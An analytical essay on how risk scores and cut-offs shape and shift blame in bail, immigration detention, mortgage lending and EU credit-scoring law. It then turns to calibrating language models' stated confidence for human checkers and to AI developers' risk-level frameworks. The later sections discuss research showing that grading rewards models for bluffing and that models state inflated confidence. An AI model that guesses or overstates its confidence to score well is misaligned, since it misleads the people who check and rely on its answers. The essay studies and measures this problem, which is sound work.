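There is some evidence that blame affects judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest changed little. We would expect this pattern if releasing someone against advice is most dangerous to a judge's career during a campaign. But judges might become harsher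 before an election even without a tool, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from the advice.

### When the advice is to detain

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its recommendations in the opposite direction. Its officers decide whether to detain people facing deportation, using software that assesses each person's flight risk and danger to the public. Until June 2017, the software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. Afterwards, the software recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

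*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after this sudden change. The share of people ICE released fell from around 10% to around 5%. Before the change, officers overrode advice to release well over half the time but almost never overrode advice to detain. When advice to detain became much more common, they overrode it only slightly more often, and supervisors reversed more of the releases officers ordered.

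The officers therefore did little to correct for a tool that had become harsher overnight. Hausman suggests this may be because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence. Unlike Albright in Kentucky, Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from the effect of the new predictions, because ICE changed its flight-risk scores at the same time.

The change was a political decision. In a statement that Defense One (2018) published a year later, the Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the recommendation so that ICE's process would align with an executive order on immigration enforcement. "Detain" now mostly reflected a decision the agency had made about everyone, though an officer reading it would naturally take it as a finding about the person in front of them.

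ICE staff also had more to explain when they released someone against the tool's advice than when they followed it. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, government inspectors later found that staff had given too little justification in 71% of the sampled releases of this kind. Requiring staff to justify overrides is sensible, but if the tool nearly always recommends detention, the requirement applies almost entirely to decisions to release. The inspectors also found that ICE had skipped the assessment for about 80,000 of some 244,000 detainees, so about a third had no recommendation for staff to follow or override.

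### What happens when judges override the tool

Judges in one large mid-Atlantic city were much more willing than ICE officers to reject advice to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers nearly 38,000 cases that 62 judges in the city decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

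When the official advice was to detain, these judges still released the defendant more than half the time. A simple theory of blame has difficulty explaining this, because releasing someone against that advice should be the most dangerous choice for a judge's reputation. The tool still affected their decisions. The release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points where its advice switched from release to detention, although the defendant's risk score also rose by one step at that boundary.

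To find out whether the overrides were good decisions, Angelova and colleagues had to separate a judge's skill from the judge's leniency. A judge who releases more people will usually see more missed court dates, even if the judge predicts them very well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 83 of every 100 defendants with a policy of releasing the 83 with the lowest scores.

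Some of those 83 people would be in jail under the judge's decisions, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool. On average, human discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For nearly 70% of judges, their overrides were no better than random choices.

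The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances when deciding on money bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted when a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while out of jail, becoming more likely to detain other people whose risk was low. Fear of blame could explain this, but so could a simple error in judging risk.

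Letting only the best judges override the tool would require identifying them reliably, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for that. The comparison assumes that judges should care only about preventing missed court dates and new arrests for a given number of releases. This was the legal standard in that city, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost.

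These results support part of Ben Green's argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people are generally poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes, and that requiring them to check its output can make a flawed tool seem safe while shielding the agencies and companies behind it from accountability. He would require an agency to show that oversight works before it adopts the tool. The mid-Atlantic city would have had trouble showing this for most of its judges, but a rule forbidding overrides would also have prevented the best 10% from using what they knew.

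### How judges use a score in public

The court data show what judges decided but not why. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings there. They described working quickly with very little information, and several worried that a person they released would hurt someone and appear in the news. One court's name for this fear came from the local newspaper. The judges knew of no similar public backlash for jailing someone harmless.

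Some judges said openly that the score shielded them from criticism. One told Esthappan that he sometimes cited it to defend a decision the victim opposed, such as releasing the defendant. At most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score didn't support their decision, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it and give another reason.

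One judge routinely ignored high scores that rested on old convictions, including that of a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine. Esthappan later watched the same judge jail a defendant with a low score who had used a high-capacity magazine in an alleged attack. Both decisions may have been right, since the tool did not take the weapon into account. But a judge who can choose when the score counts keeps most of their power. Esthappan concludes that the tools expand judges' discretion, because judges can cite the score as an official reason when it agrees with their decision and override it to be harsher without political consequences.

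Esthappan emphasises that judges used scores to justify punishment, whereas Albright found that advice led to more releases. The judge who cited the score to a victim fits Albright's result better. The two findings are compatible if advice protects judges from blame for whichever decision it supports, and if that protection matters most to judges who want to release someone. Esthappan did not measure outcomes, so the interviews cannot be used to tell how often a score changed a decision and how often judges only used it to explain one they would have made anyway.

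The officers who administer these tools can also override them before the judge decides, according to Riley, who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. A judge who says "I followed the recommendation" may therefore mean either the tool's recommendation or the officer's.

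Responsibility can also move from the system to its operator. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, as in some aircraft accidents. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An ICE officer is closer to this position than a judge is, because although the officer's name is on the decision, ICE wrote the recommendation and a supervisor can reverse any departure from it.

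Developers can also avoid blame by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Albright describes a company whose health-care algorithm turned out to be racially biased, and which responded that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors would consider. A doctor could equally say they had followed the recommendation. The Kentucky results weaken the company's defence, because advice there changed many decisions even though judges had plenty of other information.

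### The 620 line in mortgage lending

A credit cut-off may have allowed mortgage lenders to pass their mistakes on to someone else. Many American lenders sell their loans soon after making them. Other companies bundle the loans into securities and sell those to investors, which is called securitization. A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check the borrower carefully, because someone else will lose money if the borrower defaults.

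The credit score cut-off of 620 seemed to offer a way to test this. About as many people have a score of 619 as 620, but before the 2008 crisis far more of those with 620 had mortgages. The cut-off dates from the 1990s, when research by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac linked about half of all defaults to borrowers below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. That statistic may justify concern about low scores in general, but it isn't evidence that 619 is much riskier than 620.

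In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) found that among subprime loans that lenders had sold, those just above the credit score cut-off of 620 defaulted 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, even though a higher score should mean a lower risk. Their explanation was that lenders checked borrowers above the cut-off less carefully because investors were more willing to buy loans with scores of at least 620.

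A made-up example shows how careless checks above the line can reverse the order of risk.

| | Score of 619 | Score of 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 20 |
| Type of check | Thorough | Quick |
| Loans made | 70 | 90 |
| Defaults | 12 (17%) | 18 (20%) |

The two groups of applicants are equally risky, but the thorough check screens out more of the people who would default. The economists disagree about why lenders checked one group more thoroughly.

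Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that lenders were following instructions from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which directed them in the 1990s to use credit-score cut-offs to decide how closely to examine an application. The cut-offs spread through the software that lenders used. Such a rule is practical because gathering more information about a borrower takes a fixed amount of work, which is worth doing only when the risk is high enough. A lender following the rule would check an applicant with a score of 619 more thoroughly than one with 620, even if it planned to keep both loans.

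One can tell the theories apart by comparing the share of loans that lenders sold on each side of the line. If investors' preferences drove the difference in checks, lenders should have sold a larger share of loans just above 620 than just below it. If lenders were following a general rule about checks, the share could be the same on both sides. In the example, a lender that sells 80% of its loans in both groups would sell 56 loans with a score of 619 and 72 with a score of 620. Someone with data only on sold loans would see this jump in number and could easily conclude that loans above the line were easier to sell.

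The main dataset that Keys and colleagues used contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and in the default rate at 620 and 660, but no jump in the share of loans that lenders sold.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets. As Bubb and Kaufman (2011) summarise the objection in a companion paper, loans that private investors bought should not be pooled with loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, because only private investors used the 620 rule. Keys and colleagues thought the rule applied only to borrowers who provided little proof of income or assets. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, then used data on sold and kept loans and again concluded that securitization had affected checks on subprime borrowers with little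 documentation. They pointed to both the speed and the likelihood of a sale.

Bubb and Kaufman had two good answers to the objection about separate markets. At least 18% of the ordinary-sized loans in their data from 2003 to 2007 had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private investors at another, so the markets overlapped. The cut-offs also remained visible in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down. They also objected to studying only borrowers with little documentation, because how much proof a lender demands is part of how carefully it checks, and that is the behaviour the study is trying to explain.

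Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the 620 line itself, mainly because the line remained after the private investors who were supposed to have caused it were gone. The extra defaults just above 620 are therefore poor evidence that selling loans made lenders careless, though it may still have done so. The narrower result for subprime borrowers with little documentation remains in dispute.

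Who is responsible for the extra defaults depends on which explanation is right. If Keys and colleagues are right, lenders used the investors' cut-off to pass on risks they should have checked. In that case, it helps to make someone in the chain keep part of the risk, as Congress did in 2010 when it required a 5% stake in many securitized mortgages. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders were applying a rule that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had written. Bubb and Kaufman see this as a sign that large buyers could control how lenders behaved. But buyers with that much control share responsibility for the quick checks above the cut-off, and requiring someone to keep 5% of the risk would not necessarily change those checks.

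The roles changed again in November 2025, when Fannie Mae removed its minimum credit score of 620. Previously, FICO built the score and Fannie Mae set the minimum. Now Fannie Mae's own system both assesses a borrower's risk and decides how much risk is acceptable. This may help a reliable borrower with a score of 610, whom the old rule excluded automatically, but Fannie Mae can no longer attribute a refusal to another company's score.

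### When producing a score counts as the decision

European law has directly addressed the problem of a credit scorer and a lender each holding the other responsible for a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The bureau argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

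The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it, and the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the bureau because the bureau had not officially decided anything.

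The ruling does not ban credit scores. The GDPR allows automated decisions in some circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, but the person must be able to ask for human review and contest the result. The ruling also leaves open what counts as drawing strongly on a score. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If a lender instead approved 40 of every 100 applicants with poor scores after looking at their bank statements, the bureau would have a better argument that the lender was making the decision.

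Override rates would therefore be useful evidence of who is really deciding, since a formal right to override is little evidence unless people use it. EU law does not cover American bail or immigration decisions, but those decisions illustrate how widely the rates can vary. ICE officers almost never rejected advice to detain, while the judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected it more than half the time.

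In February 2025 the Court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company doing the check had actually used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If that company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An explanation of a score helps someone challenge it, but does not by itself show where the lender set its cut-off or why.

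### Evasion, or a rule that people can challenge?

Kentucky's law could be seen as a way to avoid responsibility. The state had a growing prison and jail population and wanted judges to release more people, but it gave them advice instead of an order. If a released defendant then commits a crime, the judge can cite the legislature, the legislature can cite the risk assessment, and the agency that built it can say that the judge was free to disagree.

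The defence is that judges' private discretion was even harder to challenge. Before the law took effect, judges required money bail in about two-thirds of low-risk and moderate-risk cases, usually after a phone call that lasted a few minutes and did not include the defendant. No legislator had voted for that rate, and no single judge was responsible for it. Under the law, anyone could read that the state recommended releasing these defendants without money bail, and could campaign to change that recommendation.

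Moving some of the blame away from judges may also have corrected a bias. A judge who is blamed for every release that goes wrong but not for needless detention will tend to be stricter than the public would want after weighing both harms. A legislature can weigh them more evenly because it also has to pay for the jails. But legislators fear blame too, and they may not choose a better cut-off.

However, the Kentucky rule was less public than it seems, because the law referred to risk levels that the pretrial agency defined. In March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect, the agency changed the points for several answers and raised the start of the high-risk level from 13 points to 14. The points for having another pending case, for example, rose from 5 to 7. A similar change after June would have altered who was recommended for release, without a vote in the legislature.

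ICE's change is a much clearer case of evasion. Its software turned a policy of detaining more people into what looked like thousands of separate findings about risk. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first to publish how the system worked, three years after ICE removed the recommendation to release. Before they published, a detainee's lawyer could dispute the facts of a case but had little chance of disputing the formula. They argue that enforcement policy drove the system's recommendations more than risk did. Hausman suggests that agencies should make changes like ICE's as openly as any other change of policy.

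Publishing a cut-off does not show whether it is in the right place. Albright measured how many more defendants Kentucky's judges released without money bail, but not whether those releases did more good than harm. To judge that, voters would need to know how many defendants at each risk level missed court or committed new crimes, and how many stayed in jail only because they could not pay bail.

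## Reporting an AI model's confidence to the person who checks it

People who check an AI model's answers need to know how often answers at each confidence level are correct, just as voters need to know the outcomes at each risk level to judge a bail rule. Suppose an insurer's staff ask a language model questions about the company's policies. One employee has to catch the wrong answers before customers see them but cannot check all 1,000 a day, so the software marks each answer as high, medium or low confidence. These categories describe single answers, unlike the risk levels that AI developers assign to whole models. The score here is the estimated probability that an answer is correct, so a positive outcome means a correct answer.

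### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used these probabilities to turn GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, into a fact-checker. They entered "True or False:" followed by a statement, then calculated

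score = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

If the model gives "true" a probability of 63% and "false" 27%, the score is 70%. The researchers then sorted the scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. That share rose fairly steadily with the original score, so the correction roughly preserved the ranking.

This method works well for one-word answers. For longer ones, token probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which lens is thicker at its edges. One token-based score was 0.59 for both the wrong answer, "convex", and the right one, "concave lens". The score was 0.82 for "concave", an equally correct answer. Many companies also don't release the token probabilities of their best models.

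Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so repeated sampling would have exposed the guess. But when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five answers agreed on the same wrong number. Sampling measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain. Sampling twenty answers also takes about twenty times as much computing as generating one.

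The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and requires only one answer, but the numbers are often unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better, so the models have some information about their errors that the stated numbers leave out.

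Larger models have a milder version of the same problem. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses, so the scale was in practice a handful of categories that nobody chose. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, and 85% of the answers it gave with that confidence were correct.

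Changing the scale helped a little. Every model separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, and worst on a scale from 0 to 5. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about the same as a model that always states 100% and is wrong 37% of the time.

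The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better. Both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because the top two scores are the same to three decimal places and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The five models that did worse than a random guesser are better evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Companies have since released newer models, so these results show what can go wrong but not how current models rank.

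### Grading that rewards guessing

Categories affect a model's confidence before anyone uses the model. Most tests of language models sort answers into right and not right, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. Guessing on all of them earns 30 points and produces 70 false statements on average, while admitting that it doesn't know earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who train models to do well on such tests are teaching them to bluff, much as students learn to fill in every blank on an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

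A test could discourage bluffing by deducting k points for each wrong answer. By the same cost rule that applies to banning advertisers, a guess with probability p of being right then pays only when

p > k / (1 + k)

The confidence cut-off is 50% when a wrong answer loses 1 point and 90% when it loses 9. Ordinary grading deducts nothing for a wrong answer, so a confident falsehood scores no worse than a blank.

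Better grading would not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues prove that some mistakes come from the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, for example, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. A model can still learn to decline those questions, and grading affects whether it does. The researchers want the most influential tests to be scored differently, because adding a few tests for false statements would not outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

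The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. This differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 60%, so it answers 240 of the other 400 questions wrongly and declines 160, and 29% of the answers that reach the checker are wrong. The second has a rate of 5%, so it answers 20 wrongly and declines 380, and about 3% of its answers are wrong. A ranking by correct answers would put the models level, although checking their answers is quite a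 different job.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating the right confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method of this kind. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training process makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give its reward as

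R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average penalty for the stated confidence is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

For a given answer, the model can only change its stated confidence c, so the average penalty is smallest when c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. If an answer is 60% likely to be correct, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.33 for stating 90%. The total reward for a well-calibrated answer averages p², so the model still gains by finding better answers and cannot do well by giving bad ones with low confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies the same principle to the probabilities of the tokens a model uses to state its confidence.

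In practice, this training fixes only part of the problem. When Wang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, calibration error fell, but the model's confidence scores were no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The scores were still limited to a few high values. The model's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

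Wang and colleagues explain that a model learns only from the confidence values it tries. If it states 95% in 99 of every 100 attempts, it rarely gets feedback on stating 40%. They prove that as the model tries other values less often, the push towards them shrinks proportionally. The three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their confident answers were wrong.

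Their remedy is an extra stage of training that shows the model examples across the whole range of confidence values. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate over 50 attempts at the question and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 80% for the correct attempts and 30% for the wrong ones, which still averages 60%. Adding this stage before five training methods improved calibration and ranking on 16 sets of questions and left accuracy about the same. The method needs questions whose answers a program can mark, so it is unclear how well it would work for tasks such as summarizing an insurance contract.

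### Numbers or categories for the person checking?

A well-calibrated number contains more information than a category, but people may not use it well. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether a category can lead to better decisions. They asked 149 loan specialists to approve or deny real past applications and paid a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. Each specialist decided ten applications under each of five conditions.

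| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI model's probability of repayment | 70% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

The specialists did best when they knew only whether the probability was above or below 50%. They also decided about 7% faster than with the exact number. Adjusting for differences between the applications reduces the advantage over the exact number from 4 points to 3.

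Less information helped because the specialists gave too much weight to their own impressions. Suppose the model puts an applicant at 55% and a specialist privately thinks 40%. A specialist who sees "55%" may treat it as weak support and deny the loan. A specialist who sees only "above 50%" is more likely to approve, because that label also covers applicants at 95% and so sounds like stronger support. Approving was the better choice in this experiment because the model had already used everything on the application and the specialists knew nothing more.

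The position of the cut-off mattered as much as the grouping. Categories with cut-offs at 30% and 70% did no better than having no AI model. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that 50% would work best, because the cost rule gives 50% when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as they were here. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as on a refused good customer would need a cut-off of 80%, and a label designed for 50% would mislead its staff.

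The experiment supports well-placed categories more than it supports human checkers. A rule that followed the model with a 50% cutoff would have been correct 82% of the time, eight percentage points better than the specialists' best result. Approving every application would have been correct 66% of the time, almost as often as the specialists were without help.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no such advantage for categories when people checked facts. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web, so they often had information that GPT-4o lacked. Participants were right 72.3% of the time with the exact calibrated score, 72.5% with only three categories, and 68.9% with no AI score. Replacing the exact score with three categories did no measurable harm.

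The fact-checkers saw each category as its average probability (24%, 57% or 81%), and the loan specialists saw the cut-off itself and could look up how the signal had performed. The results therefore support categories that come with numbers, but neither experiment tested whether a bare label such as "high confidence" would work.

A confidence phrase is easily separated from the range it stands for. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers asked models to choose among ten phrases, including "likely" for 60% to 70% and "highly likely" for 80% to 90%, and to return only the phrase. If a developer passed on "likely" without its range, the checker would have to guess what it meant, as Kentucky's judges had to guess about "moderate".

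The fact-checking experiment also suggests using categories to decide which cases people should check. When the model's score was near 50%, participants were right 62% of the time and clearly beat the model. When the score was below about 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the model. Using the model's answer in those cases and sending people the rest raised overall accuracy to 74.9%, and hiding the model's score from the people made almost no difference. People add less as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate on this task than the model alone.

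### Why calibration is not enough for an expert

Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use predictions, explains on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog why good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. A person can safely treat a calibrated number as the true probability only if they know nothing else relevant. But organisations usually ask experts to check a model because they might have other relevant knowledge.

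Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about drug doses with a stated confidence of 80%, and 800 of the answers are correct. The confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. But 100 of the questions concern patients with kidney disease, and the model gets only 40 of those right. A doctor who knows that the patient has kidney disease should put the chance of a correct answer at 40%, but can't tell this from the 80% figure. The doctor needs a separate figure for these patients, or at least a warning that the 80% is an average across different kinds of patients.

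Hullman also notes that calibration describes many cases as a group, while a doctor may have to defend a single decision. A "high confidence" label might nevertheless protect a doctor from blame for approving a wrong answer, as advice to release defendants may have protected Kentucky's judges.

Experts can also make mistakes when they combine a good prediction with their own knowledge. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve the performance of professional radiologists on average in an experiment. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both partly reflected the same image. Giving them more information about the patient did improve their performance.

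The text around an answer also affects how much people trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's trust came closer to the model's accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

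Showing the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for reporting its confidence. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment with 752 people in which displaying the reasoning, whether short or long, made people agree with the AI more. It did not help them judge when to trust the AI, and they made less use of relevant facts that only they knew.

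### Two reports on the same 1,000 answers

Suppose the insurer's employee receives a short report that sorts 1,000 answers into 500 high, 300 medium and 200 low confidence. The report helps the employee decide where to start, but no outcome could show that it is wrong. A fuller report adds the model's average stated confidence and the share of answers that turned out to be correct.

| Category | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct | Errors expected | Errors found |
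|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 95% | 85% | 25 | 75 |
| Medium | 300 | 75% | 70% | 75 | 90 |
| Low | 200 | 40% | 50% | 120 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 73.5% | 220 | 265 |

The "high" answers contain three times as many errors as the model's stated confidence implies. Chance does not explain the excess, because a model with 95% accuracy would almost always make between 15 and 35 errors in 500 answers. The five-point gap in the medium category is less certain to be real, because chance alone would produce one that large about one time in twenty.

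The bottom row makes the model look better calibrated than it is. Its stated confidence is only 4.5 points too high overall, because its underconfidence about the "low" answers partly cancels its overconfidence elsewhere. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across the three categories is 8.5 points.

The fuller report also changes what the employee should do. Suppose checking an answer costs 1 unit and always reveals an error, while an error that reaches a customer costs 10. An answer is then worth checking if it has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. If the employee relied on the stated 95%, they would leave all 500 "high" answers unchecked and expect to lose 250 units, but they would actually lose 750. Checking all 500 would cost 500 units.

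### What a report should contain

The fuller report still leaves out how many answers are close to the cut-off. This matters a great deal for language models because their stated confidence bunches on a few values. In Dai and Wang's tests, LLaMA-4-Maverick stated exactly 90 for 36% of its answers. Changing the definition of "high" from "more than 90" to "90 or more" would move all of those answers into the category, and few people would notice the change in wording.

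Suppose "high" means 90% or more in the insurer's system, and the model stated exactly 90% for 180 of the 500 "high" answers. Of those 180, 135 were correct, compared with 290 of the other 320. The insurer could redefine "high" as more than 90%, check the 180 and accept the 320 unchecked. The checks would cost 180 units and the 30 remaining errors would cost 300, for a total of 480, slightly less than the 500 for checking everything. However, the error rate among the 320 is 9.4%, so close to the 10% limit that the insurer should confirm it on new answers first.

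The insurer also needs to know how often the answers that nobody normally checks are wrong. If the employee reviews only medium and low answers, errors in the high category stay hidden unless customers complain. Checking 100 randomly chosen "high" answers would be enough to reveal a large problem. About 5 would be wrong at the stated accuracy of 95%, compared with about 15 at the actual 85%.

The cut-off should come with the name of whoever set it and their reason. The insurer chose 90% because it thinks an error costs ten times as much as a check. Another department with more to lose from errors could see from this that it needs a higher cut-off. Without the reason, it might assume that "high" meant "safe for any purpose".

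The figures need a date because developers replace models often, and a new version may be more accurate but worse calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than older models in the same family. A rule for revising the figures commits someone to repeating the test. Without one, the old figures could stay in use because nobody had a reason to question them, as happened with flood maps.

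The evidence for these items varies, and most of them are inferences from how categories have failed elsewhere.

| Item | Example for the redefined "high" category | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | About 91% correct | Experiment: in fact-checking, three categories with probabilities worked as well as exact scores |
| Observed frequency | 290 of 320 correct | Inference: the error cannot be seen without it, but neither the loan nor the fact-checking experiment tested leaving it out |
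| Count near the cut-off | 180 answers at exactly 90%, just outside | Inference from measurements of bunching |
| Who set the cut-off, and why | Claims department; an error costs ten times as much as a check | Experiment that the cut-off's position matters; inference that checkers should know who chose it |
| Date and model version | October 2026, current version | Inference |
| Rule for revision | Retest on random answers every three months and whenever the model changes | Inference |

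An experiment could test the inferred items fairly easily. Researchers could give some checkers the short report and others the full one, plant a known number of errors among the "high" answers, and count how many each group catches. They should also record how long the checking takes, because a report won't help checkers who are too busy to read it.

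## Fixed risk levels in AI developers' reports and in law

AI developers also assign risk levels to whole models, based on how much harm a model could do or help someone else do. The level usually determines which safeguards the developer must have before it releases the model, and sometimes before it trains the model further. Nobody can check these levels against outcomes the way a court can check "moderate risk" against the share of defendants with that label who missed court. This is because there are few models at each level, and the harms are rare disasters that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Readers therefore depend on what the developer publishes about its tests.

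### Three sets of levels

Most developers' frameworks have a similar design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then test their models for them. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In announcing this version, OpenAI defined two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests. Because the levels are defined only in words, OpenAI has to decide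 later which scores reach them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", and the company sets an alert threshold below each one to allow for progress between tests. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cyberattack level but not the level itself. The alert threshold lets the company report that a model is close to a level but hasn't reached it, which a two-way label cannot do.

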